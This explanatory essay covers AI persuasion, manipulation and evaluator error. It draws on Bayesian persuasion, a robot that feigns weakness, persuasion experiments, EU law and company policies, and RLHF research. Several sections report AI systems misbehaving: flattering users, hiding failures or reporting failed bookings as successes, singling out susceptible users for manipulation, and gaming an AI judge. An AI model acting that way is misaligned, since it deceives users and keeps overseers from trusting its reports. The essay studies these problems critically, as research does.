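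Bluffing about one's own position is a harder case. An agent that states a false minimum for its principal creates a false belief, even if many negotiators consider this normal. Refusing to disclose the minimum withholds information instead, and usually protects the principal just as well. Calling a flexible target non-negotiable also risks losing a deal that the principal would have accepted.

### Reputation and repeated dealing

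Exploiting a counterparty costs more when they might come back. Suppose a seller charges a buyer 95 instead of 80, and the buyer would otherwise return for three more purchases at 80, each earning the seller a profit of 20. The seller gains 15 now but loses 60 in later profits if the buyer finds out and leaves. Overcharging is profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 25%.

In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) cite research showing that negotiators who feel better about one negotiation tend to get better economic results in the next. They also describe a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which warmer agents did better on all the main measures. Dominance was especially effective for claiming a larger share. An agent can therefore be firm about the price and pleasant about everything else, although a warm manner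 does not guarantee fair terms.

An agent that deals fairly may still get less from a single negotiation. In Zhu and colleagues' tournament, agents that made a better impression than their opponents tended to take a slightly smaller share of the surplus. A principal who expects to meet the same people again has more reason to accept a smaller share than one who sells to strangers.

Repeated dealing also doesn't correct every unfairness. Godazgar and colleagues kept the same three players together for ten rounds and found little sign that the disadvantage of those labelled as AI shrank. Unfair dealing harms a seller's reputation only if people discover it, and the volunteers in Project Deal didn't discover much. If an overcharge has just a 10% chance of being discovered, the seller in the example still gains an average of 9 from each returning buyer.

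## Persuasion and the rules against manipulation

A seller who lies about a rival's price profits from a mistake the lie caused. An AI system with a good model of a listener could influence that person's beliefs more subtly, by choosing which facts to present, in what order and in what tone. Much of this is harmless, and good teachers do it every day. How much a persuader can change someone's beliefs depends on how well that person reasons about the evidence and the persuader's motives.

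### The prosecutor and the rational judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow worked out how far someone can persuade a listener who makes no mistakes. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions whether or not the defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty equally bad, so she convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. He must then report the full result honestly, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

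With no evidence, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with a test that flags every guilty defendant and some of the innocent ones. If it flags an innocent defendant with probability x, the chance that a flagged defendant is guilty is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

The probability that a flagged defendant is guilty is at least 50% as long as x, the share of innocent defendants the test flags, is no more than 3/7. At exactly 3/7, the test flags 60% of all defendants, and the judge convicts everyone flagged, knowing that half of them are innocent.

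No honest test can persuade the judge more than 60% of the time. A rational person's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average to her earlier belief, because if she could predict which way the evidence would move her, she would already have changed her belief. Here the judge ends up at 50% in six cases out of ten and at 0 in the other four, which averages to the 30% she started with. In general, if a listener starts with a belief of p and acts only when her belief reaches a higher level c, an honest persuader can succeed at most p/c of the time.

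A credulous judge, who simply takes the prosecutor's word, has no such protection. The prosecutor can call every defendant guilty.

| Evidence and judge | Defendants convicted | Innocent people convicted, as a share of all defendants | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence, rational judge | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Test that always reveals the truth | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Prosecutor's best honest test, rational judge | 60% | 30% | 70% |
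| Prosecutor's word, credulous judge | 100% | 70% | 30% |

The rational judge gets 70% of verdicts right with the prosecutor's test, the same as with no evidence. The test can't make her verdicts worse on average because she could always ignore it, much as an equilibrium strategy in poker guarantees a player the value of the game. But it doesn't make them better either, because the prosecutor designed it to be only just convincing enough for her to convict.

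She would do better if she could commit in advance to a stricter standard, even though she dislikes both kinds of error equally. If the prosecutor knew that she required 90% certainty, his best test could flag only about 5% of innocent defendants. She would convict a third of all defendants and get 97% of verdicts right. A listener who knows that someone is trying to persuade her therefore has a reason to demand stronger evidence than she would from a neutral source.

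Kamenica and Gentzkow also show when persuasion can benefit the persuader. The listener must not already be inclined to do what the persuader wants, and small changes in her beliefs must not change her decision. If the judge started out 60% sure of guilt, she would convict everyone by default, so the prosecutor would do best to investigate nothing. They apply the same reasoning to lobbyists who choose which studies to fund and to sellers who offer free trials.

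### When the listener can't see what was left out

The judge's protection depends on knowing how the prosecutor chose the evidence. Someone talking with a chatbot usually doesn't know how it chose which facts to present. Suppose ten facts bear on a conclusion. Four favour it, and each of those doubles the odds that it is true. The other six count against it, and each halves the odds. A listener who starts at 50% and hears all ten should end up at 20%. If the chatbot presents only the four favourable facts, she ends up at 94%, although every statement was true. If she knew that there were ten facts and that the chatbot would mention all the favourable ones and no others, she could infer that the remaining six were unfavourable and would end up at 20%.

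A persuader can also gain by working out which listeners are credulous. Suppose one judge in five takes the prosecutor's word, the rest believe only verified test results, and the prosecutor could get away with lying. Lying to all of them would convict only 20% of defendants, so he does better to use the honest test, which convicts 60%. If he can tell the judges apart, he can lie to the credulous ones and use the honest test with the others, which raises the total to 68%. The whole increase comes from the credulous judges, just as the extra profit in the pricing example came from buyers who hadn't checked the rival's price.

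### A robot that pretends carrying is hard

A persuader can also mislead through actions. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) gives the example of a robot and a person setting a table. Both want plates on the table, but each would rather the other carried them. In each of two rounds, either can bring up to two plates, but they can't carry at the same time. Both get 1 point for every plate on the table. A carrier loses θ × u² points for bringing u plates in a round, where θ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. The robot has both values of θ, but the person knows only her own.

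A second plate in the same round adds 1 point and subtracts another 3θ. A robot that isn't trying to influence anyone therefore carries two plates if its θ is below 1/3 and only one if θ is between 1/3 and 1. When a robot brings only one plate, an unsuspecting person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and takes over.

Losey and Sadigh compared four models that the robot could have of the person:

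- A conservative robot acts as if the person already knew its costs, so it has nothing to gain from pretending.
- An optimistic robot assumes it can make the person believe anything about its costs.
- A robot with a rational model assumes the person knows that it may be trying to mislead her.
- A robot with a trusting model assumes the person learns from its actions but never suspects that it chose them to influence her.

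| Robot's model of the person | Plates the robot carries | Plates the person carries | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Optimistic | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Trusting | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational, person has little idea of the robot's costs | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational, person is fairly sure the robot's costs are low | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |

The optimistic robot's score of 4 assumes that the person believes it. The robot with the trusting model has to get the person to believe it, so it brings one plate in the first round and none in the second. It scores 0.4 points more than the conservative robot, but the person scores 2 points less and the table ends up with one plate fewer.

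A rational person works out which robots would gain by pretending. The robot scores 4 − 8θ if it carries everything and 3 − θ if it pretends, so pretending is worthwhile whenever θ is above 1/7. If she initially thought every θ from 0 to 1.5 was equally likely, her average estimate after a single plate is 4/7, compared with 2/3 for a trusting person. Both estimates are above 1/3, so both people carry the plates. If she had good reason to think the robot's costs were low, her estimate would be only 0.22 and the trick would fail, but a trusting person with the same knowledge would still fall for it. Suspicion therefore protects her only if she also knows something about what robots can do.

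Misleading someone doesn't always harm them. In a simulation where a robot and a person pushed a table towards a goal, the robot with the trusting model first pulled the table the wrong way. This convinced the simulated person that the robot wasn't interested in the goal, so the person took over. Both did better than with a conservative or optimistic robot. But when the simulated people didn't learn from the robot's actions, the trick could leave the robot worse off than if it had helped. Playing the best response to a poker opponent can also backfire when the model of the opponent is wrong.

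Losey and Sadigh then asked ten volunteers to keep a simulated pendulum upright with the help of a robot. One version of the robot always helped. The other was rewarded by its designers for making the person do more of the work, and it sometimes unbalanced the pendulum to do so. With the second version, people spent significantly more of the time controlling the pendulum, but it stayed upright less.

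Participants also misread the robot's goal. Asked on a seven-point scale whether it wanted to keep the pendulum upright, they gave the helpful version 5.60 and the disruptive one 3.45, although both versions had that goal. They were almost as confident that they understood the disruptive robot (5.05) as the helpful one (5.45). These answers show that someone can draw the wrong conclusion from a robot's behaviour and still feel that she understands it, so victims of such tricks may not complain. Ten people are too few to estimate how often the tricks would work.

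Losey and Sadigh see a use for such robots in rehabilitation, where patients practise less if a machine helps too much. A robot could also tell patients that it will hold back so that they get more practice. Losey and Sadigh didn't test whether telling patients would work as well.

### Large experiments on AI persuasion

An AI system that talks with people has far more ways to influence them than one that carries plates. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how well 19 language models could change opinions on 707 political issues, in three experiments with 76,977 people. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made.

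Additional training in persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more so. These are relative gains, so if a model normally moved opinions by 8 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% gain would bring that to about 12 points and a 27% gain to about 10. Tailoring messages to the individual and using larger models mattered less. The successful methods worked by getting models to find and use information quickly, but they also made the models less accurate.

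Researchers have also begun to compare AI with more skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with three groups of people in conversations about social and political issues: ordinary online workers, the top performers in a separate persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions and eleven continental champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. Early systems had been no more persuasive than people on average, and those that faced professional debaters couldn't match them. The new result may not carry over to face-to-face debate, because text suits a system that can produce a detailed answer in seconds and deprives debaters of their voice and presence.

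A model can be more persuasive without being manipulative. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tried to measure manipulation directly in nine experiments with 10,101 people. The researchers counted how often a model used manipulative cues, which they treat as a sign of harm in the process. They separately measured how far people's beliefs or behaviour changed, which they treat as a sign of harm in the outcome. Either can occur without the other. For example, a false deadline is a manipulative cue even if it fools nobody, and a sincere but mistaken argument can lead someone into a bad investment.

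A control group in these experiments read information cards and made their decisions without talking to the model. If people who talked to it changed their minds more often, the reason could be manipulation, but it could also be that they were able to ask questions. To isolate the effect of manipulation, researchers have to compare a manipulative conversation with an honest one about the same decision.

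*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, although nobody had told the chatbots which tactics to use. A chatbot given a sales target may therefore manipulate customers even if the company never asked it to.

### Information, tailoring or error

Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that the models persuaded people mainly by giving them information, rather than by tailoring messages to them. A listener who changes her mind after hearing a relevant fact is behaving sensibly. However, the fall in accuracy means that some of the information that persuaded people was false, and false information can persuade only people who don't recognise it as false.

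Even the true claims may have moved people too far. Suppose an undecided listener thinks a chatbot is right about such questions 85% of the time. After it takes a side, she should be 85% sure that side is right. If training for persuasion has reduced its accuracy to 70%, she should be only 70% sure, but she has no way of knowing that. Like the person carrying plates, she interprets what the system does as if nobody had designed it to influence her.

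An AI system doesn't need a model of the individual to exploit an error that most people make, just as a poker player can exploit habits common among amateurs without having studied a particular opponent. For example, it can try to persuade people by producing many plausible claims faster than anyone could check them.

The small average effect of tailoring is only partly reassuring. If tailoring moved 2% of listeners by 20 points and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be 0.4 points. Researchers running a large experiment could conclude that tailoring hardly matters even if a few people were at serious risk. An assistant that remembers months of conversations may also have much more information about its user than a researcher can gather about a stranger in a single session.

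### European law

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, contains two bans on manipulation. The first covers AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or subliminal ones, which work below the level of consciousness. It applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

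The second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Here too, the system must materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Both bans apply whether distortion is the objective or the effect, so neither requires proof that the company intended it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

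In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's ability to decide for themselves. One of its examples of exploiting a vulnerability is an algorithm that aims advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who desperately need money. By contrast, it doesn't think a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is likely to cause significant harm, even if quitting is unpleasant. The guidelines aren't binding, and the courts have the final say.

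The harm condition excludes many cases. If a chatbot pressures a million people into paying €15 too much, the overpayment alone may not significantly harm any of them, though consumer law could still apply. The second ban doesn't mention temporary weaknesses such as tiredness or a recent bereavement. A system that exploits them would have to fall under the first ban, so a regulator would have to show that it used a manipulative or deceptive technique. Under the Act, ordinary advertising that complies with the law isn't in itself harmful manipulation.

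### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version lists red lines for every use of the models, including a promise not to allow their use for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI had also told models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda in an earlier version, introduced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

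OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values to judge situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the red lines unchanged.

Two of the five values apply directly to persuasion. According to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026), OpenAI wants its models to be truthful about what they know and do, and to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that models shouldn't tell people what they seem to want to hear. Models may take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

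The new version also lets a model use what it remembers about someone, but not "merely because it is available", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. If they ask how the model used their information, it should answer fully and correctly.

Mowshowitz quotes a passage about people's mistakes in which OpenAI asks its models to consider how users might respond if they had more information or more time to think. For example, a model can warn someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it later. But it should leave the decision to them, and not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as if they had already decided it.

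The red line doesn't define manipulation, and the words "targeted or scaled" leave some doubt about whether it covers isolated cases. Most of the other rules are defaults that users or developers can change. Some of OpenAI's promises about transparency cover only its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, and it encourages but doesn't require other companies that build on its models to follow them. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

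### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, emphasises character and judgement more than the Model Spec does, a contrast that Mowshowitz thinks the latest update has widened. The constitution's rule on manipulation is still quite specific. Claude may try to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only if the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it must not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

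As a practical check, the constitution also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. Companies that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but they can't make it work against users, for example by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions.

The rules against manipulation concern Claude's own attempts to influence people. If a user asks for a one-sided speech or research on fraudsters' tactics, Claude must judge the request by its possible harms and benefits. Writing a persuasive essay on request isn't a lie, because the user knows it doesn't represent Claude's view. Voters who later read the essay may not know that, and the honesty rule doesn't protect them.

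The rule also leaves Claude to judge what counts as a weakness. Fear of a real danger is a relevant emotion, but most people fear a plane crash more than is warranted by the risk. An accurate appeal to safety could work mainly through this exaggerated fear.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's rule instead concerns what a model is able to do. In September 2025, the company added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on severe risks from its most advanced models. A model reaches the threshold if it is good enough at manipulation that someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe, large-scale harm. The company must then review the evidence that its safeguards are adequate before it releases the model to the public.

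A threshold of this kind can identify a dangerous model before anyone misuses it, whereas Article 5 bans particular systems and uses. But the threshold doesn't prohibit any particular conversation, and a model well below it could still persuade a lonely person to hand over their savings. Measuring whether a model reaches the threshold is also difficult, because nobody can ethically test whether it causes severe harm on a large scale. Experimenters have to measure smaller changes in belief or behaviour instead, and these may not predict the effects of months of use.

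### Is all adaptation manipulation?

A sceptic could argue that none of these rules can work, because every attempt to communicate exploits psychology. A doctor who says that 90% of patients survive an operation makes it sound safer than one who says that 10% die. She has to choose some wording, and any wording will influence the patient. Defining manipulation as the use of knowledge about how people think would make all good teaching manipulative.

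The objection is right that adapting to a person doesn't by itself make influence manipulative. Influence is manipulative if it works through the person's errors or weaknesses. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* instead defines manipulation as an AI system covertly steering someone towards a hidden objective. That definition is easier to apply, because a researcher can check whether there was a hidden objective. But it doesn't cover a salesman who openly wants a sale and gets it by wearing down an exhausted customer. Three tests help to distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion.

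One test is disclosure, or whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. The doctor can give both figures and explain why she mentioned survival first. The robot that pretends carrying is hard can't explain itself without revealing the pretense. Researchers can run this test by telling only some participants which tactics a chatbot is using, then comparing how far each group's beliefs shift. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* evaluates an interface that discloses tactics. But warnings can also make people reject good advice, so a smaller shift doesn't prove that the influence was manipulative. The prosecutor passes the test completely, since the judge knows exactly how he designed his investigation.

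Accuracy is easier to check, at least for factual claims. Requiring it rules out invented deadlines and false reports about a rival's stock. But a chatbot that mentions four facts and leaves out six can still pass, unless the test covers the overall impression as well as each sentence. A useful test is whether the listener would have roughly the same belief after hearing everything relevant that the system knows.

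The test of endorsement on reflection is whether a person would approve of how the system influenced them if they had the relevant facts and time to think. This test comes closest to what matters but is the hardest to apply, because the system has to predict the person's judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't show which of a person's choices are mistakes. A system with a stake in the outcome can also easily be biased towards predicting approval.

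It is also better to ask what people would have approved of before the influence began than whether they approve afterwards, because a system that can change what people want could make them grateful for almost anything. People can often say in advance what they approve of. For example, someone who wants to exercise more can ask an assistant to nag her and make her feel guilty when she skips a day.

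The tests give different results in the following cases, so passing one of them isn't enough.

| Influence | Would it still work if disclosed? | Is the overall impression accurate? | Would the person endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simpler explanation for a beginner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nagging that the user asked for | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The prosecutor's honest test | Yes | Yes | Probably not, since the judge would prefer a test that reveals the truth |
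| Four favourable facts out of ten | Only partly | No | No |
| A true offer, timed for when the user is tired | Probably not | Yes | No |
| The robot that carries one plate | No | No | No |

Rules based on truthfulness miss an offer made to a user who is too tired to think clearly, because every word of the offer may be true. An assistant that can detect this tiredness could instead suggest that the user decide in the morning. Flattery can also pass for helpfulness, particularly when a model has learned to flatter from users' ratings.

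Disclosure helps least when people can't use what they learn from it. A child may not understand that a cartoon character is trying to sell something, and few adults can adjust for an accuracy rate they have never seen. In such cases, the system's designer has to limit the influence itself. The designer could, for instance, stop rewarding a model for changing people's minds, or subtract points for every false claim. If a false claim adds 1 point for persuasion and accuracy checks catch 30% of false claims, the penalty for each one caught has to exceed about 3.3 points for false claims to lower the model's score on average.

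## Evaluators who make mistakes

A model can learn flattery and other bad habits from the people who rate it. Developers use ratings to train models and to decide which ones to release, so evaluators' mistakes can affect everyone who uses those models.

### Training on approval

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers to a request or pick the better of two. Asking people every time would be too slow, so developers usually train a second program, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then repeatedly adjust the language model to make highly rated answers more likely.

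If evaluators tend to miss the errors in some answers, those answers get high ratings and become more common, just as good answers do. This can happen even if the model has no intent to mislead anyone.

In an idealized version, training changes the probability of an answer y from P<sub>0</sub>(y) to P(y), where

P(y) is proportional to P<sub>0</sub>(y) × exp(r(y)/λ)

Here r(y) is the predicted rating, and a larger λ keeps the trained model closer to the original model. piKL uses the same formula to keep a program close to human play, with the human players in place of the original model. As λ approaches 0, the trained model gives only the answer with the highest predicted rating, which is a best response to the reward model.

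Unlike the safer poker methods, RLHF sets no limit on the worst possible loss. A large λ limits how far the model can move from its starting point, but not how much harm that move can do. The budget in Hu and colleagues' poker program has the same weakness. A bad reward model harms the people who rely on the answers, while a poker program with a bad model loses its own chips.

### A worked example

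Suppose evaluators approve 90% of right answers and 20% of plainly wrong ones. A model that answers honestly is right 70% of the time, so its approval rate is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

Now suppose that 1% of the model's answers are wrong but so convincing that evaluators approve them 95% of the time. The table shows what happens if training rewards each way of answering according to its average approval.

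| Training | Convincing wrong answers | Approval | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 69% | 69% |
| λ = 0.1 | 12% | 72% | 62% |
| λ = 0.05 | 65% | 86% | 25% |
| λ = 0.02 | Almost 100% | 95% | Almost none |

A developer who watched only the approval rate would think the model was improving.

The damage is harder to spot if evaluators approve convincing wrong answers a little less often, say 80% of the time. They still approve right answers more often, so the model has no reason to stop giving right answers. But they approve convincing wrong answers more often than plainly wrong ones. If the model makes all its wrong answers convincing, approval rises from 69% to 87% while accuracy stays at 70%.

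### Experiments with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found much the same pattern with real people. The researchers trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. They checked the evaluators against the known correct answers for both tasks.

For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model based on human judgements of similar answers and another based on people's general preferences between chatbots. For programming, a pilot study found that evaluators mostly ran a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten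 for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

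Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which reanalyses the reading result with general preferences, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points in that case. After training, arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their evidence looked better, and faulty programs were harder to read.

The evaluators hadn't become careless. They spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, and most of them made more errors on those than on programs from the model before training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

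The researchers also tried a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write faulty code, but it did little better than chance on these models. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few answers may be fooled too.

### Users who are easier to influence

Paid evaluators usually rate answers to other people's requests, so a model knows little about them, but users who click thumbs-up have often just told the model a lot about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a model might do with that information.

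In "On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback", researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations were about personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded encouragement, and to report that failed bookings had succeeded.

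In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only some users susceptible. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them from what they said about themselves and treated everyone else appropriately. Similarly, the prosecutor who could tell which judges were credulous did best by lying only to them.

Average approval would hardly reveal such behaviour. If a harmful reply raised approval among the susceptible 2% from 40% to 90%, the overall rate would rise by one percentage point. The trained models also often passed standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

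Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the model being trained stopped lying about failed bookings and began to discourage users from booking at all.

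All the users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The results therefore show what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how many real users would give them.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

An evaluator can reason correctly and still reward the wrong behaviour if she doesn't see everything the system did. Suppose she reads a log of an assistant's work on an optional task. To her, a reported failure is worth −5, a concealed failure −6, and leaving the task alone 0. If the log mentions no error, she can't tell whether the assistant left the task alone or failed and hid it.

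If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure, she values a clean log at −0.6, much better than the −5 for an honest report. Training on her ratings would therefore teach the assistant to hide failures. Hiding a failure would stop earning a better rating than reporting it only if, whenever she saw a clean log, she thought it more than 83% likely that the assistant had hidden one.

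*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. It uses the term "deceptive inflation" for a system getting better ratings by making people overestimate its work. The opposite problem is "overjustification", in which a system wastes effort proving that it has done well. The paper's example is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

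"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, not on chance, a system that maximizes her ratings but not her actual interests must make its work look better than it is, do worse work to make a better impression (overjustification), or both. More suspicion doesn't fully solve the problem, because an evaluator who distrusts every log with little output encourages overjustification.

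A designer who knows what the evaluator can see, and what she infers from it, can correct for her mistakes. Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four small simulated cases where ordinary training led to the wrong behaviour. It produced the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of these to luck. Sometimes no correction is possible, because different preferences would produce exactly the same ratings. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar ambiguity between people's preferences and their errors.

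### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a model update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also found that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

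The same kind of evidence then influenced the decision to release the model. Small trials suggested that users liked it, and OpenAI's other tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

OpenAI made several changes at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the problem came from user ratings. It does show that approval can mislead a developer, first as a reward and then as a test. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. It had already said in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

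### When ratings favour agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on preferences makes a model more likely to agree with a user's mistake. With light training, this happens if answers that agree with the mistake get higher ratings on average than answers that correct it. With heavier training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high ratings can have the same effect, even if corrections get higher ratings on average.

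The effect also depends on how often the original model agrees with a particular mistake. If it agrees a fraction p of the time, the change under light training is roughly proportional to p(1 − p). The change is therefore small if the model rarely agrees with the mistake and largest if it agrees about half the time.

To see how often ratings favour agreement, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On about 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

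Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the rating of any answer that agrees with a mistake. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. For example, if every agreeing answer scored 0.8 and every correction 0.7, the penalty would be 0.1. The penalty leaves the original model's sycophancy in place, and it requires a reliable way to recognize agreement with a mistake. The researchers proved that it changes the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't test it in training.

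They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because she may share the answer's misconception. If so, ordinary users' ratings would be riskier than those of independent evaluators.

### Adding a critic

Some developers replace human evaluators with an AI judge, which also makes mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge was a weaker model that stayed unchanged during training. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

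With the judge alone, ratings kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to write text that influenced the judge without solving the problem. The judge's assessments became shorter and more superficial.

The researchers then added a critic that argued against each solution before the judge decided. The critic scored 1 − r when the solver scored r, which rewarded it for pointing out errors that the judge would otherwise miss. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training then.

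But the critic could exploit the judge's errors too. In early trials it won almost every time with long criticisms, so the researchers limited them to 150 words. With an even weaker judge, the critic often invented errors. Letting the solver reply made that judge more reliable, but the solver's replies became more aggressive.

Kenton and colleagues think participants in such debates will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Newer models have overtaken the ones the researchers used. It is also unclear how well debate would work on questions without a definite answer, where a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

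### When the system is right

Because evaluators make mistakes, a system can also have an honest reason to question a judgement. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics. The researchers at first thought that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several wrong. When they checked with the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these, Astra's answers to those problems proved right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

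Suppose expert solutions are right 94% of the time, a system is right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that only the expert is wrong is

0.06 × 0.98 = 0.059

and the probability that only the system is wrong is 0.94 × 0.02 = 0.019. If they disagree and one of them is right, there is a 76% chance that it is the system. If the system were right only 80% of the time, the chance would fall to about 20%.

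A system can easily overestimate its own reliability, though. When Chandra and colleagues repeated the test without web access, Astra failed three more problems, two of which it wrongly rejected as impossible to solve. The researchers could settle the disputed answers because experts could recalculate each result. Many judgements of advice or writing are harder to check.

### Contesting a judgement openly

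A system that doubts an evaluator's judgement can say so, explain its reasoning and leave the decision to her, which gives her a chance to correct her error. It can instead exploit the error by giving whatever answer it expects her to approve, whether that is a convincing mistake of its own or the wrong answer in her answer key.

Some adaptation to an evaluator is honest. A clearer explanation of a correct answer may also win her approval, but by helping her judge better. A useful test is whether the system would give the same answer if it expected someone with more time and all the relevant information to check it. The rules on manipulation similarly distinguish between offering good reasons and exploiting weaknesses.

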